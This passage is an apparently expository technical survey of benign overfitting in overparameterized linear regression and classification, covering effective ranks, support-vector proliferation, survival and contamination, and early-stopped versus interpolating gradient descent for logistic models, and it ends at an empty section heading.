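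θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where X has one training input per row and y lists the responses.

Suppose first that there are D directions, all with variance λ, and that D is much larger than n. The training inputs are then nearly orthogonal, with squared length about Dλ. Adding εᵢxᵢ/(Dλ) to the solution is enough to fit the noise εᵢ in example i. The sum of these n terms has squared length about nσ²/(Dλ), so it adds noise with variance nσ²/D to the prediction at a fresh input. If D is 100n, this is only one per cent of the original noise variance.

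For unequal variances, two *effective ranks* take the place of D:

r_k = Σ_{i>k} λᵢ / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

Both equal the number of directions after the k-th if those directions have equal variance, and both are smaller otherwise. Let k∗ be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. If k∗ is below a constant fraction of n, the noise adds an expected squared error of order

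σ² (k∗/n + n/R_{k∗}).

The first term is the usual error from estimating k∗ coefficients from n examples. The second is the error from fitting the remaining noise with the weak directions, as in the simple case. If k∗ is larger, the added error is at least a constant multiple of σ².

The total variance must also be small compared with nλ₁, or the minimum-norm solution will shrink the true coefficients. The weak directions must therefore be numerous but carry little variance in total. For a fixed infinite sequence λ_k = k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k+1), Bartlett, Long and colleagues prove that both requirements hold only if α = 1 and β > 1. This is the slow decay that Mallinar and colleagues had in mind. Many more spectra meet both requirements when the dimension is finite but grows faster than n. The strong variances can then decay exponentially, as long as every direction also has the same small added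 variance, and these additions sum to a total that is negligible compared with n but not exponentially small.

Most of this theory uses the Euclidean norm, for which the formula above exists. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to minimum-ℓp-norm interpolators for every fixed p above 1, which excludes the ℓ1 norm associated with AdaBoost.

### When every training example is a support vector

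One can use these results for classification by fitting the labels ±1 as if they were real-valued responses. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, showed conditions under which this gives exactly the maximum-margin classifier.

Write the weight vector as w = Σ βᵢxᵢ and let K be the n × n matrix of inner products xᵢ·xⱼ. The maximum-margin problem is equivalent to maximising

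y·β − ½ βᵀKβ subject to yᵢβᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Without the constraints, the maximum is at β = K⁻¹y, which gives the minimum-norm fit to the labels. If this β satisfies yᵢβᵢ > 0 for every i, the constraints have no effect, so the two solutions coincide and every training example is a support vector.

High dimension makes this likely. When the inputs are nearly orthogonal and equally long, K is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so each βᵢ is close to a positive multiple of yᵢ. For Gaussian inputs and large n, Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the solutions coincide with probability at least 1 − 2/n, for all possible labelings at once, if

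Σλᵢ ≥ 72 ( n √(ln n) √(Σλᵢ²) + n^(3/2) (ln n) λ₁ + 1 ).

If all variances are equal and the labels do not depend on the inputs, d > 10n ln n + n − 1 is enough.

The true threshold in this last case can be found by inverting K in blocks, which shows that yᵢβᵢ is positive exactly when the minimum-norm fit to the other n − 1 examples gives example i a signed score below 1. That score is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance n/d. The largest of n such scores is about √(2n ln n / d), which is below 1 once d exceeds 2n ln n. For 1,000 examples, the threshold is about 13,800 dimensions, compared with 70,000 in the theorem. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) identified this sharp transition for Gaussian features in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, and conjectured that the ℓ1 version of the maximum margin requires a much higher dimension.

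Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, extended the result beyond Gaussian features and allowed each label to depend on its own input in any way. They also quote an asymptotic formula of Buhot and Gordon, by which 99.8 per cent of the examples are already support vectors when there are ten times as many dimensions as examples.

Older theory bounds the error of a maximum-margin classifier by the fraction of training examples that are support vectors. Here that fraction is 1, so the bound is useless. The size of the margin doesn't reliably predict the error either. In simulations with 32 examples, Muthukumar and colleagues increased the number of features in two settings. The margin grew in both, but the test error rose when the features were independent with equal variance and fell when they were all noisy copies of one informative variable.

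### Survival and contamination

The main example of Muthukumar and colleagues has a two-level covariance, controlled by three exponents p > 1, 0 ≤ r < 1 and 0 < q ≤ p − r:

- The dimension is d = n^p.
- There are s = n^r strong directions, each with variance λ = n^(p−q−r).
- Each of the other directions has variance close to 1.

A larger q makes the strong directions weaker, and at q = p − r all directions have equal variance. The clean label is the sign of the input's coordinate along one strong direction, which the learner does not know. (If the true rule combines several strong directions, a rotation reduces it to this case.) Let U be this coordinate divided by its standard deviation, so U is standard normal.

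At a fresh input, the fitted score has the form

S·U + C·V,

where V is another standard normal variable, independent of U. The *survival* S is the share of the true coefficient that the fit retains. The *contamination* C is the standard deviation of everything that the other directions add. If the fit has weight ŵⱼ on direction j and the true direction is t, then S = √λₜ ŵₜ and C² is the sum of λⱼŵⱼ² over all other directions.

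A regression that predicts U has expected squared error (1 − S)² + C², which tends to zero only if S tends to 1 and C tends to 0.

A classifier disagrees with the clean label when the score and U have opposite signs, that is, when SU² + CUV < 0. Dividing by CU² gives the condition V/U < −S/C. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a Cauchy distribution, so the probability of disagreement is

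½ − (1/π) arctan(S/C), or equivalently (1/π) arctan(C/S) when S is positive.

The classification error therefore depends only on the ratio of S to C. With S = 0.01 and C = 0.001, the squared error is 0.98, almost the same as for always predicting zero, but the sign is wrong for only 3.2 per cent of inputs.

### Where regression fails and classification succeeds

A rough calculation gives the sizes of S and C when q > 1 − r. In this range the strong directions contribute little to K, so K is close to d times the identity and the fit is approximately Σ yᵢxᵢ/d.

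- *Survival.* The mean of yU is (1 − 2ν)√(2/π), because the mean of |U| is √(2/π) and flipped labels count negatively. Adding n examples gives S ≈ √(2/π)(1 − 2ν) nλ/d, which is of order n^((1−r)−q) and tends to zero.
- *Contamination.* Direction j adds nλⱼ²/d² to C². The strong directions together add n^(−(2q+r−1)), and the weak ones add n^(−(p−1)).

Dividing one by the other gives

(C/S)² ≈ (π/2)(1 − 2ν)⁻² [ n^(−(1−r)) + n^(−2g) ], where g = (1 − r) + (p − 1)/2 − q.

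Since r is below 1, this tends to zero exactly when g is positive. Muthukumar and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that confirm these thresholds for the minimum-norm fit:

| Range of q | Squared error in regression | Disagreement with the clean label |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − r | tends to 0 | tends to 0 |
| Between 1 − r and (1 − r) + (p − 1)/2 | tends to 1 | tends to 0 |
| Above (1 − r) + (p − 1)/2 | tends to 1 | tends to ½ |

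The regression column is for exact, noise-free values of U, so the failure in the middle row comes from shrinkage of the signal, not from label noise.

The shrinkage is easiest to see in a toy model from the same paper. The training inputs are evenly spaced points on an interval, the features are sines and cosines, and the true function is cos x. About n^(p−1) higher-frequency cosines agree with cos x at every training point, and the minimum-norm fit divides the signal among cos x and these copies. Away from the training points the copies differ and largely cancel, so even a small remaining share of cos x can determine the sign. The threshold is the same as for Gaussian features, although for the toy model the authors prove only that classification succeeds below it.

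These results apply to the maximum-margin classifier wherever every example is a support vector. For the two-level covariance, this holds if p > 2 and q > 3/2 − r, a range that overlaps with the middle row. Where the two overlap, gradient descent on the logistic loss therefore approaches a consistent classifier.

Take p = 3, r = ½ and q = 1.25. The middle row covers q from 0.5 to 1.5, and the support-vector condition requires q > 1. With a flip rate of 0.1, the approximations above give:

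| Examples | Dimension | S/C | Disagreement | Zero-one risk | Squared error in regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁶ | 1.4 | 19% | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 10¹² | 4.5 | 6.9% | 0.16 | 0.998 |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹⁸ | 14 | 2.2% | 0.12 | 0.9999 |

The disagreement falls as n^(−1/4), and the dimensions are impractically large. But the support-vector condition is probably stricter than necessary. In an experiment with 529 examples, 12,167 dimensions (p = 3/2) and r = ½, every example was a support vector when q was about 0.7 or higher. The maximum-margin and minimum-norm classifiers also had very similar test errors.

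Label flips only multiply the survival S by 1 − 2ν, so a flip rate ν below one half slows convergence but does not change the limits in the table of ranges. A flip rate of 0.1 multiplies C/S by 1.25. When C/S shrinks as n^(−1/4), offsetting this takes about 2.4 times as many examples.

Rescaling the trained direction cannot fully repair the logistic risk here, although it would in the cluster model. η(x) jumps from ν to 1 − ν at the class boundary, so with ν = 0.1 the ideal score jumps from −2.20 to 2.20, which no linear score can do. Even the exactly correct direction, at its best scale, has a logistic risk of about 0.43 by numerical integration, compared with a minimum of 0.325. The minimum-norm fit's scores on fresh inputs tend to zero, so its logistic risk tends to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 while its zero-one risk approaches the Bayes risk.

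### The surrogate loss behind the maximum margin

The two-level model assumes that a linear rule generates the clean labels. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, dropped this assumption and asked what the maximum-margin classifier converges to. The input has a fixed number k of strong coordinates u, with almost any distribution, followed by a high-dimensional weak part v. The label may depend on the input in any way. The main conditions are:

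- The length of v stays between two positive constants.
- The weak parts of different examples become orthogonal fast enough as n grows. If v is Gaussian with equal variances that sum to a constant, it is enough that n³ ln d / d tends to zero.
- The weak part has a negligible effect on predictions for fresh inputs.
- The distribution of u, y and the length of v settles down as d grows, so that the limiting problem has a minimiser of bounded size.

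The argument is short if the weak parts are exactly orthogonal. The maximum-margin classifier is the shortest w that gives every example a signed score of at least 1.

1. Fix the weights a on the strong coordinates. Example i then has a signed score yᵢ uᵢ·a from these coordinates.
2. If this is less than 1, the weak weights have to supply the shortfall, 1 − yᵢ uᵢ·a. By orthogonality, this adds the squared shortfall divided by ‖vᵢ‖² to the squared length of w, without affecting the other examples.
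3. The total squared length is therefore ‖a‖² plus the sum of these costs. After division by n, the first term vanishes and the sum becomes an average.

In the limit, a minimises

E[ max(0, 1 − Y u·a)² / ‖v‖² ].

This is the expected *squared hinge loss*, with less weight on examples whose weak part is long. Gradient descent minimises the logistic loss on the training set, but the direction it approaches minimises a different loss on the population. The result holds even when some examples are not support vectors, since examples with no shortfall add nothing to this population loss.

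The squared hinge loss is a reasonable surrogate because it satisfies the classification-calibration condition of Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, and its minimiser over all functions, 2η(x) − 1, has the same sign as the Bayes classifier. But the minimisation here is only over linear functions of u, which the comparison inequalities do not cover, so the signs may be wrong.

Shamir proves two positive results, both assuming that a linear rule on the strong coordinates separates the clean labels with a margin. The first result says that if these coordinates are bounded, the minimiser gets every clean label right when the flip rate is below some positive threshold that depends on the distribution. As the flip rate tends to zero, the minimiser approaches a rule that gives every example a signed score well above zero, and a small change in the weights cannot reverse the signs. The second result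 allows any flip rate below one half but requires that, given the label, the strong coordinates consist of a component along one fixed direction and an independent, symmetric component orthogonal to it. Reflecting the orthogonal component leaves the expected loss unchanged, so the unique minimiser must lie along the fixed direction.

Without symmetry, a low flip rate can be enough to cause failure. Shamir adapts a construction that Long and Servedio used against boosting with convex losses. With a flip rate of 0.05, it has four equally likely inputs, two of them identical, and every clean label is +1:

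| Strong coordinates | Score under the squared-hinge minimiser |
|---|---|
| (0.05, −0.05), twice | −0.03 |
| (1, 0) | 1.24 |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 0.53 |

The weight vector (1, 0) classifies all four inputs correctly. But the flipped copies of the third input penalise a large first weight, so the minimiser raises the score of the last input through the second weight, at the expense of the first two inputs. The minimiser gets half the clean labels wrong, and its zero-one risk is one half, while the Bayes risk is 0.05. With the same inputs and a flip rate below about 0.039, it classifies all four correctly, as expected from the first positive result.

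Regression is more fragile than classification. By a similar argument, the minimum-norm interpolator approaches a weighted least-squares solution. The weights make no difference if the mean response is a linear function of the strong coordinates, but otherwise they can change the solution greatly. In one of Shamir's examples, y = exp(x₁), x₁ is uniform on an interval around zero, and the expected squared length of the weak part equals y. The best linear coefficient on x₁ is positive, but the interpolator's coefficient tends to zero. Such an error doesn't harm a classifier if the sign of the score stays the same.

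### Several classes, and a ridge penalty

With more than two classes, *cross-entropy* usually replaces the logistic loss, and gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches a multiclass maximum-margin classifier. Wang, Muthukumar and Thrampoulidis (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification*, compare this classifier with the minimum-norm least-squares fit and with a set of binary maximum-margin classifiers, one for each class against the rest. They give a condition on the training data under which all three interpolate and have equal accuracy. They also bound the error of the least-squares fit and conclude that all three overfit benignly if the dimension is high enough.

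Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution in Binary Classification*, return to two clusters centred at μ and −μ, now with unequal variances. They study the ridge solution

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + κI)⁻¹y,

where κ ≥ 0 is the strength of the penalty and κ = 0 gives the minimum-norm interpolator. The weak directions act as a penalty of their own, because the sum of their variances enters the analysis as an addition to κ. Without label flips and with a large enough μ, the solution behaves like (Σ + (Λ/n)I)⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise and Λ is κ plus that sum. The best possible direction is Σ⁻¹μ. In the strong directions the solution applies nearly the right correction for unequal variances, and in the weak ones it just follows μ.

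A larger penalty moves the solution away from Σ⁻¹μ but also reduces the noise it picks up. Tsigler and colleagues show that, without label flips, increasing the penalty never helps significantly once the weak directions have a high enough effective rank. In some cases it makes no difference, and in others it does harm by destroying the correction for unequal variances.

As in the equal-variance case, label flips add a noise component that does not depend on μ and dominates when μ is very large. The conditions for benign overfitting are then the same as in linear regression, with k∗/n and n/R_{k∗} both small. With flips, however, Tsigler and colleagues prove the bound in only one direction, so they do not show that these conditions are necessary.

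A penalty can be more useful when labels are wrong. In the earlier cluster example with a flip rate of 0.1, the interpolator's signal-to-noise ratio levelled off at about 41. The ratio for the plain sum of signed examples, which is the limit of an infinite penalty, does not level off, and is about 314 at ‖μ‖² = 100,000. This gain matters only when the noise has heavy tails.

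## Logistic regression with a fixed signal, stopped early or run to interpolation

In the cluster and spiked-covariance models, the label probability is nearly constant on each side of the class boundary. In the logistic regression model it changes gradually, so inputs near the boundary have ambiguous labels however large the sample is. Wu and colleagues studied gradient descent under this model and showed that the excess logistic risk and the excess zero-one risk both tend to zero if training stops at the right time. If training continues, the logistic risk tends to infinity, and fitting the noisy labels also reduces accuracy somewhat.

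### The model

The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … along their principal directions. There may be infinitely many directions, but the variances have a finite sum T. A true weight vector w∗ determines the label probability:

η(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x·w∗)).

The ideal score ln(η/(1 − η)) is then x·w∗. Since this score is linear in x, w∗ attains both the Bayes risk and the smallest possible logistic risk L∗. Let s be the standard deviation of x·w∗, which measures signal strength and does not grow with n. By numerical integration, the Bayes risk is about 0.33 for s = 1 and 0.22 for s = 2.

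At least n of the variances are positive, so the training set is separable with probability one, even though no linear rule separates the two classes in the population. If infinitely many variances are positive, one fixed distribution meets these conditions at every sample size. The positive results below therefore apply to collecting more data from the same distribution, a case the cluster theorems do not cover.

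The vector w∗ may have infinite length, as long as s is finite. For example, if λᵢ = 1/i² and every weight equals 1, the squared length of w∗ is a sum of infinitely many ones, but s² = π²/6, so s is about 1.28.

### A stopped iterate stays close to any comparator

Let L̂(w) be the average logistic loss on the training set. It is convex, and it is *β-smooth*, which means that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Gradient descent starts at w₀ = 0 and uses a step size γ of at most 1/β. The central lemma compares its position after t steps with an arbitrary fixed vector u, the *comparator*:

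‖w_t − u‖²/(2γt) + L̂(w_t) ≤ L̂(u) + ‖u‖²/(2γt).

The proof follows the squared distance to u.

1. Expanding the square after one step gives

 ‖w_{t+1} − u‖² = ‖w_t − u‖² + 2γ ∇L̂(w_t)·(u − w_t) + γ²‖∇L̂(w_t)‖².

2. By convexity, ∇L̂(w_t)·(u − w_t) is at most L̂(u) − L̂(w_t).
3. By smoothness, each step lowers the training loss by at least (γ/2)‖∇L̂(w_t)‖². The last term in step 1 is therefore at most 2γ(L̂(w_t) − L̂(w_{t+1})).
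4. Together, these give ‖w_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖w_t − u‖² + 2γ(L̂(u) − L̂(w_{t+1})).
5. Add this up over the first t steps. The training loss never rises, so each of the t loss terms is at least L̂(w_t). Dividing by 2γt gives the lemma.

Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* that this lemma is close to a textbook result. Choosing u to minimise the training loss and dropping the distance term ‖w_t − u‖² gives the standard guarantee that gradient descent converges at rate 1/t. On separable data no minimiser exists, so the freedom to choose u is essential, and the distance term controls the norm of w_t.

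While the training loss is at least L̂(u), the lemma implies that ‖w_t − u‖ ≤ ‖u‖, so ‖w_t‖ ≤ 2‖u‖. Suppose training stops at the first step where the training loss is at most L̂(u). With the step sizes that Wu and colleagues allow, this last step adds at most 1 to the norm. The stopped iterate therefore fits the training data at least as well as u and has a norm of at most 1 + 2‖u‖.

### From the lemma to the excess logistic risk

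The natural comparator is w∗, but it may be infinitely long. Wu and colleagues use a truncated version u_k, which keeps the k principal directions that contribute most to the variance of x·w∗ and sets the other weights to zero. The excess logistic risk of the stopped iterate w_t is the sum of four differences:

| Difference | Bound |
|---|---|
| L(w_t) − L̂(w_t) | uniform convergence over a ball of radius 1 + 2‖u_k‖ |
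| L̂(w_t) − L̂(u_k) | at most 0, by the stopping rule |
| L̂(u_k) − L(u_k) | the same uniform convergence bound |
| L(u_k) − L∗ | at most half the variance of the omitted part of x·w∗ |

Uniform convergence applies again because the norm is bounded. The stopped iterate only reaches the training loss of u_k, which is close to L(u_k) and so cannot be far below L∗.

If the failure probability is δ and T‖u_k‖² is at least 1, the resulting bound is, up to a constant factor,

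L(w_t) − L∗ ≤ √( T‖u_k‖² ln²(n/δ) / n ) + variance of the omitted part.

The second term vanishes only if k grows with n, and the first then vanishes only if ‖u_k‖ grows more slowly than √n/ln n. Wu and colleagues remark that it is enough for the norm to grow more slowly than n, but a norm of n^0.9 would make the first term grow like n^0.4. Their conclusion still holds, because ‖u_k‖ is finite for every k and k can grow as slowly as necessary. So for every distribution in the model, gradient descent with a suitable stopping time is logistically consistent and, by the comparison inequality, also calibrated and consistent.

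In the example with λᵢ = 1/i² and all weights equal to 1, ‖u_k‖ is √k and the omitted variance is about 1/k. Apart from constants and logarithms, the two terms are √(k/n) and 1/k. Both equal n^(−1/3) when k = n^(1/3). With a million examples, k is 100 and each term is 0.01. The comparison inequality then gives a rate of only n^(−1/6) for the zero-one risk.

When w∗ has finite length, it can serve as the comparator. Training then stops somewhat later, and a more careful argument gives a faster rate. Near the optimum, two scores with similar logistic risk are similar, so the difference between their training losses fluctuates less than either loss alone. In a fixed finite dimension d, the rate improves from √(d/n) to d/n, up to logarithmic factors. With λᵢ = 1/i² and weights that shrink fast enough, it improves from n^(−1/2) to n^(−2/3).

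The first bound also holds when the labels do not follow a logistic model, if we measure the excess against the best linear score. The comparison inequality requires the excess over the best score of any kind, so this version of the bound does not imply a bound on the zero-one risk.

### The choice of stopping time

The stopping rule is an *oracle* rule because it depends on L̂(u_k), which cannot be computed without knowing w∗. The theorem shows that a good stopping time exists on the path but does not give a way to find it. In practice one would keep the iterate with the lowest held-out loss, but Wu and colleagues do not analyse such a rule.

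Bounding the norm with an explicit penalty has much the same effect as stopping. Let u_λ minimise L̂(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖², and set λ = 1/(γt), so that a thousand steps of size 0.1 correspond to a penalty of 0.01. Taking u_λ as the comparator in the lemma gives

½‖w_t − u_λ‖² − ½‖u_λ‖² ≤ γt (L̂(u_λ) − L̂(w_t)) ≤ γt ∇L̂(u_λ)·(u_λ − w_t).

At the penalised minimum the gradient of L̂ equals −λu_λ, so the right-hand side is −u_λ·(u_λ − w_t). Rearranging gives

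½‖w_t‖² + ‖u_λ‖² ≤ 2 u_λ·w_t.

The angle between w_t and u_λ is therefore at most π/4, and the ratio ‖w_t‖/‖u_λ‖ lies between 0.585 and 3.415. Both bounds hold at every step for every smooth convex loss. Wu and colleagues note that, as a result, their risk bounds carry over to penalised logistic regression with little change.

Paik and colleagues also relate the stopped and penalised solutions, using the objective. At step t, the training loss at w_t plus (λ/4)‖w_t‖² is at most the minimum over u of the training loss at u plus λ‖u‖². In their experiments on linear, logistic and Poisson regression, the two solutions had similar risks and followed similar paths.

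An angle of 45 degrees is a loose guarantee. For separable data, both paths approach the maximum-margin direction, so the angle between them tends to zero. If the support vectors span the same space as all the training inputs, penalties can be matched to steps so that the distance between the paths also tends to zero, even as both norms go to infinity. Without that condition, the distance may grow. Wu and colleagues show this with two positive examples in the plane, such as (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25), for which the distance grows under any matching, though extremely slowly.

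### Training without stopping

The logistic risk diverges on separable data because the norm of w_t tends to infinity and its direction approaches a unit vector w̃.

Choose a small number g > 0 and consider inputs x for which |x·w̃| is at least g, ‖x‖ is at most 10√T and |x·w∗| is at most 10s. If g is small enough, such inputs have some positive probability P. Once the direction of w_t is within g/(20√T) of w̃, the score of each of these inputs has size at least ‖w_t‖g/2. Because |x·w∗| is bounded, the less likely label still occurs with probability at least 1/(1 + exp(10s)). Whenever the label disagrees with the sign of the score, the loss is at least ‖w_t‖g/2. Hence

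L(w_t) ≥ P · (‖w_t‖ g/2) / (1 + exp(10s)),

which tends to infinity with the norm.

Calibration fails at the same inputs because their implied probabilities tend to 0 or 1, while η(x) stays at least exp(−10s) away from both. The calibration error therefore stays above a positive constant. The implied probability tends to 0 or 1 at almost every input, so the limiting error is at least the mean of min(η, 1 − η)². This bound is about 0.12 for s = 1, even if the direction is exactly right.

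### How fitting noise tilts the direction

Interpolation can harm the zero-one risk only through the direction of the weight vector. Wu and colleagues proved a lower bound that holds for every linear interpolator at once, including the maximum-margin classifier. They assume that the dimension d is about n ln n, that w∗ involves only k of the d dimensions, and that n is at least a constant times k ln k.

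We can rescale the inputs to have variance 1 in every direction without changing the labels or the set of interpolating rules. The rescaled weight vector then has a signal part ψ in the k relevant directions and a nuisance part ν in the others.

1. *Bad examples.* The labels are noisy, so no signal part fits them all. With high probability, every ψ gives at least n/(8(1 + exp(s))) training examples a signed score below −0.4‖ψ‖. For s = 1 this is about 3.4 per cent of the sample.
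2. *Repair.* An interpolator has to lift all m of these examples above zero with its nuisance part. Their inputs in the nuisance directions are independent random vectors of length about √d. A unit vector cannot give all of them a signed score above √(2d/m).
3. *Tilt.* Therefore 0.4‖ψ‖ ≤ ‖ν‖√(2d/m), which means that (‖ν‖/‖ψ‖)² is at least 0.08m/d. Since m is a fixed fraction of n, the weight vector makes an angle θ with the true direction for which tan²θ is at least a constant times n/d.
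4. *Cost.* A small tilt θ changes the prediction on a wedge of inputs with probability θ/π. These inputs lie near the boundary, where |2η − 1| is also of order θ. The excess zero-one risk is thus of order θ², or more precisely about 0.1 s tan²θ.

For d of order n ln n, the argument gives a lower bound of order 1/ln n. The published theorem states a larger bound, 1/√(ln n), but its proof does not support this because the last step treats 1 − 1/√(1 + x) as order √x for small x, when it is about x/2. With all constants set to one, reducing the excess to 0.05 would require about e⁴⁰⁰ examples under the published rate and e²⁰, or roughly 500 million, under the corrected one. Under both rates, the number of examples required is exponential in a power of 1/ε, where ε is the target excess. Stopped training needs only polynomially many, so the contrast Wu and colleagues draw still holds but is weaker.

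The order n/d cannot be improved for all interpolators, as the following construction shows. It starts from the true direction and adds the shortest nuisance part that raises every negative signed score to just above zero. The result interpolates, and its tilt satisfies tan²θ ≈ 0.19n/(d − n) when s = 1. With n = 1,000 and d = n ln n ≈ 6,900, the excess zero-one risk is only about 0.003.

The bound is evidence of slow convergence but does not prove inconsistency, since 1/ln n tends to zero. It also depends on how fast the dimension grows. With d = n², it would be of order 1/n, which rules out very little. The theorem does not apply to a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions.

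However, the construction uses w∗, which is not available to gradient descent. For inputs with equal variances, the minimum-norm fit to the same 1,000 labels makes an angle of about 81 degrees with the true direction, and its excess risk is about 0.15. The maximum-margin classifier should be similar, because most examples are support vectors at this dimension. Stopping early would not help, because the first step of gradient descent is proportional to the sum of the signed examples, which is already 81 degrees from the true direction. Measuring the effect of interpolation itself requires unequal variances, for which early stopping works.

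Wu and colleagues simulated such a case with n = 1,000, d = 2,000 and λᵢ = 1/i². The first 100 weights of w∗ were 1 and the rest were 0. Both excess risks were small when gradient descent was stopped appropriately, and they grew as it began to interpolate. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Soudry and colleagues, by contrast, longer training raised the loss on held-out images but lowered the error rate.

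Wu and colleagues conjecture that the maximum-margin classifier's excess zero-one risk stays above a positive constant, especially when the variances decay fast. In *Benefits of Early Stopping GD for Logistic Regression*, Wu also includes a decay condition and specifies that the constant does not depend on n. A proof would show that this classifier, which gradient descent approaches, is inconsistent and not just slow to converge.

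### Gaussian mixtures with flipped labels

Alex Buna, Shirley Xiaoqi Liu and Patrick Rebeschini asked whether stopped training is merely better than interpolation or the best possible. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, their 2026 paper, returns to two Gaussian clusters centred at μ and −μ, with covariance matrix Σ and flip rate ν. The separation now stays fixed as n grows. The Bayes classifier uses the direction w∗ = Σ⁻¹μ, and

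η(x) = ν + (1 − 2ν)/(1 + exp(−2x·w∗)).

When some labels are wrong, the ideal score is again bounded, so a linear rule's excess logistic risk never reaches zero. The usual comparison inequality bounds the zero-one risk using this excess over the unrestricted optimum L∗, so its bound does not reach zero either.

The best linear score nevertheless has the right direction, since its weight vector is ρw∗ for some ρ between 0 and 2. Any weight vector is a multiple of w∗ plus a part orthogonal to μ. The scores from the two parts are independent, and the second score has mean zero and does not depend on the label. Removing the second part therefore lowers the expected loss, by Jensen's inequality.

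Buna and colleagues compare against this minimiser instead. For a weight vector w whose norm is at most 4‖w∗‖ + 1 and whose logistic risk is already close enough to that of ρw∗, they prove

R(w) − R∗ ≤ C (L(w) − L(ρw∗)).

The bound has no square root because both sides are quadratic near the optimum. The logistic risk curves upwards around ρw∗, so its excess is at least a constant times the squared distance from ρw∗. The zero-one risk grows with the square of the tilt, as in the logistic model.

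The formula for the constant C gives more than a billion when the largest variance is 1, μ is a unit vector in the direction of largest variance, and ν = 0.1. The theorem therefore gives useful information about rates but little about accuracy at realistic sample sizes.

Their stopping rule ends training when ‖w_t‖ first reaches 4‖w∗‖. By the comparator lemma, the factor 4 ensures that the training loss is then no higher than that of ρw∗. If it were higher, the iterate would be closer to ρw∗ than the origin is, so its norm would be below 2‖ρw∗‖ ≤ 4‖w∗‖, contradicting the rule. This is again an oracle choice, because it requires knowing ‖w∗‖.

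The rates depend on how many directions matter at a given sample size. Find the threshold h at which the number of directions with variance at least h equals nh. For variances that decay smoothly and fast enough, the excess zero-one risk of the stopped iterate is of order h:

| Variances | Excess zero-one risk |
|---|---|
| λᵢ of order i^(−2a), with a > ½ | n^(−2a/(2a+1)) |
| λᵢ of order exp(−bi), with b > 0 | (ln n)/n |

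Buna and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any learning method, whether or not its classifier is linear, there is a μ with ‖Σ⁻¹μ‖² ≤ 2/λ₁ for which the expected excess risk is at least of this order. Stopped gradient descent is therefore minimax optimal for these spectra.

The experiments used gradient descent on 972 examples in 3,888 dimensions with a flip rate of 0.1, once with variances proportional to i⁻² and once with exponentially decaying ones. In both cases, the excess zero-one risk first fell and then rose as training approached interpolation. As the sample size increased across runs, the risk at the oracle stopping time fell at close to the predicted rates.

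For interpolators, they prove a lower bound of order (1 − 2ν)n/d whenever d is at least some constant multiple of n. This confirms the corrected order from the logistic model without assuming that w∗ involves few directions, because after rescaling, a rotation can place any signal in a few coordinates. When d is of order n ln n, the bound is again of order 1/ln n. With a million examples and all constants set to one, this is 0.07, compared with 0.0001 for the stopped rate n^(−2/3).

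### When the dimension is a fixed multiple of the sample size

If d/n converges to a large enough constant, the bound n/d no longer tends to zero, and every linear interpolator has excess zero-one risk above a positive constant. With decaying variances, early-stopped training still reaches the rates in the table, so it is consistent while the interpolators are not.

The constant may be small. For any set of positive variances, the interpolator built from the true direction in the logistic model has an excess of about 0.006 at d = 4n and s = 1. The minimum-norm fit for inputs with equal variances has an excess of about 0.14 at the same ratio. Neither figure changes with n.

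This *proportional regime* has a large literature, including work by Andrea Montanari and colleagues on the maximum-margin classifier. Buna and colleagues describe its results as precise formulas for the limiting error, often given as systems of equations that are hard to analyse. Most of this work assumes equal variances. When all variances are equal and d is proportional to n, the minimax lower bound of Buna and colleagues shows that no classifier has a vanishing worst-case excess, so one cannot attribute the constant excess to interpolation alone.

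### Recalibrating after training

Since the logistic risk diverges because of the norm, one can try to repair it after training by rescaling the score. In the cluster example, rescaling recovered nearly all the lost logistic risk. In the Gaussian logistic model, the result depends only on the angle θ between the trained and true directions, measured after rescaling the inputs to equal variances. At the scale that best approximates x·w∗, the remaining error in the score has variance s² sin²θ. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most ¼, so

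excess logistic risk after rescaling ≤ s² sin²θ / 8.

A classifier whose direction converges to the true one is therefore consistent under logistic loss after rescaling, even if it interpolates. If the angle between the two directions does not shrink to zero, rescaling cannot eliminate the excess logistic risk.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, make this division for classifiers in general. They call a predictor calibrated if, among all inputs to which it assigns probability 0.8, for example, 80 per cent have a positive label. This is weaker than approaching η(x), since a rule that assigns the overall share of positive labels to every input satisfies it. The expected loss of any classifier is then the sum of two parts:

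- The *calibration error* is the amount by which the best possible transformation of the predicted probabilities would reduce the loss.
- The *refinement error* is the loss that remains after that transformation.

The usual fix is *temperature scaling*, which multiplies all scores by one positive number fitted on held-out data. This does not change the sign of any score, so accuracy stays the same.

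The two errors reach their minima at different points in training. Berta and colleagues tracked both while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that neither was lowest at the epoch with the lowest validation loss. They also prove that in regularised high-dimensional logistic regression, the two errors are smallest at different penalties.

They propose applying temperature scaling after every pass through the data and choosing the pass with the lowest loss after scaling. The chosen network keeps its fitted scale. This gave a lower test loss across several architectures and kinds of data. The method also addresses the problem of stopping too early in the experiment of Soudry and colleagues. But it only selects a pass on the existing path, so it cannot help if every pass has a poor direction.

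### Why the positive theorems still hold

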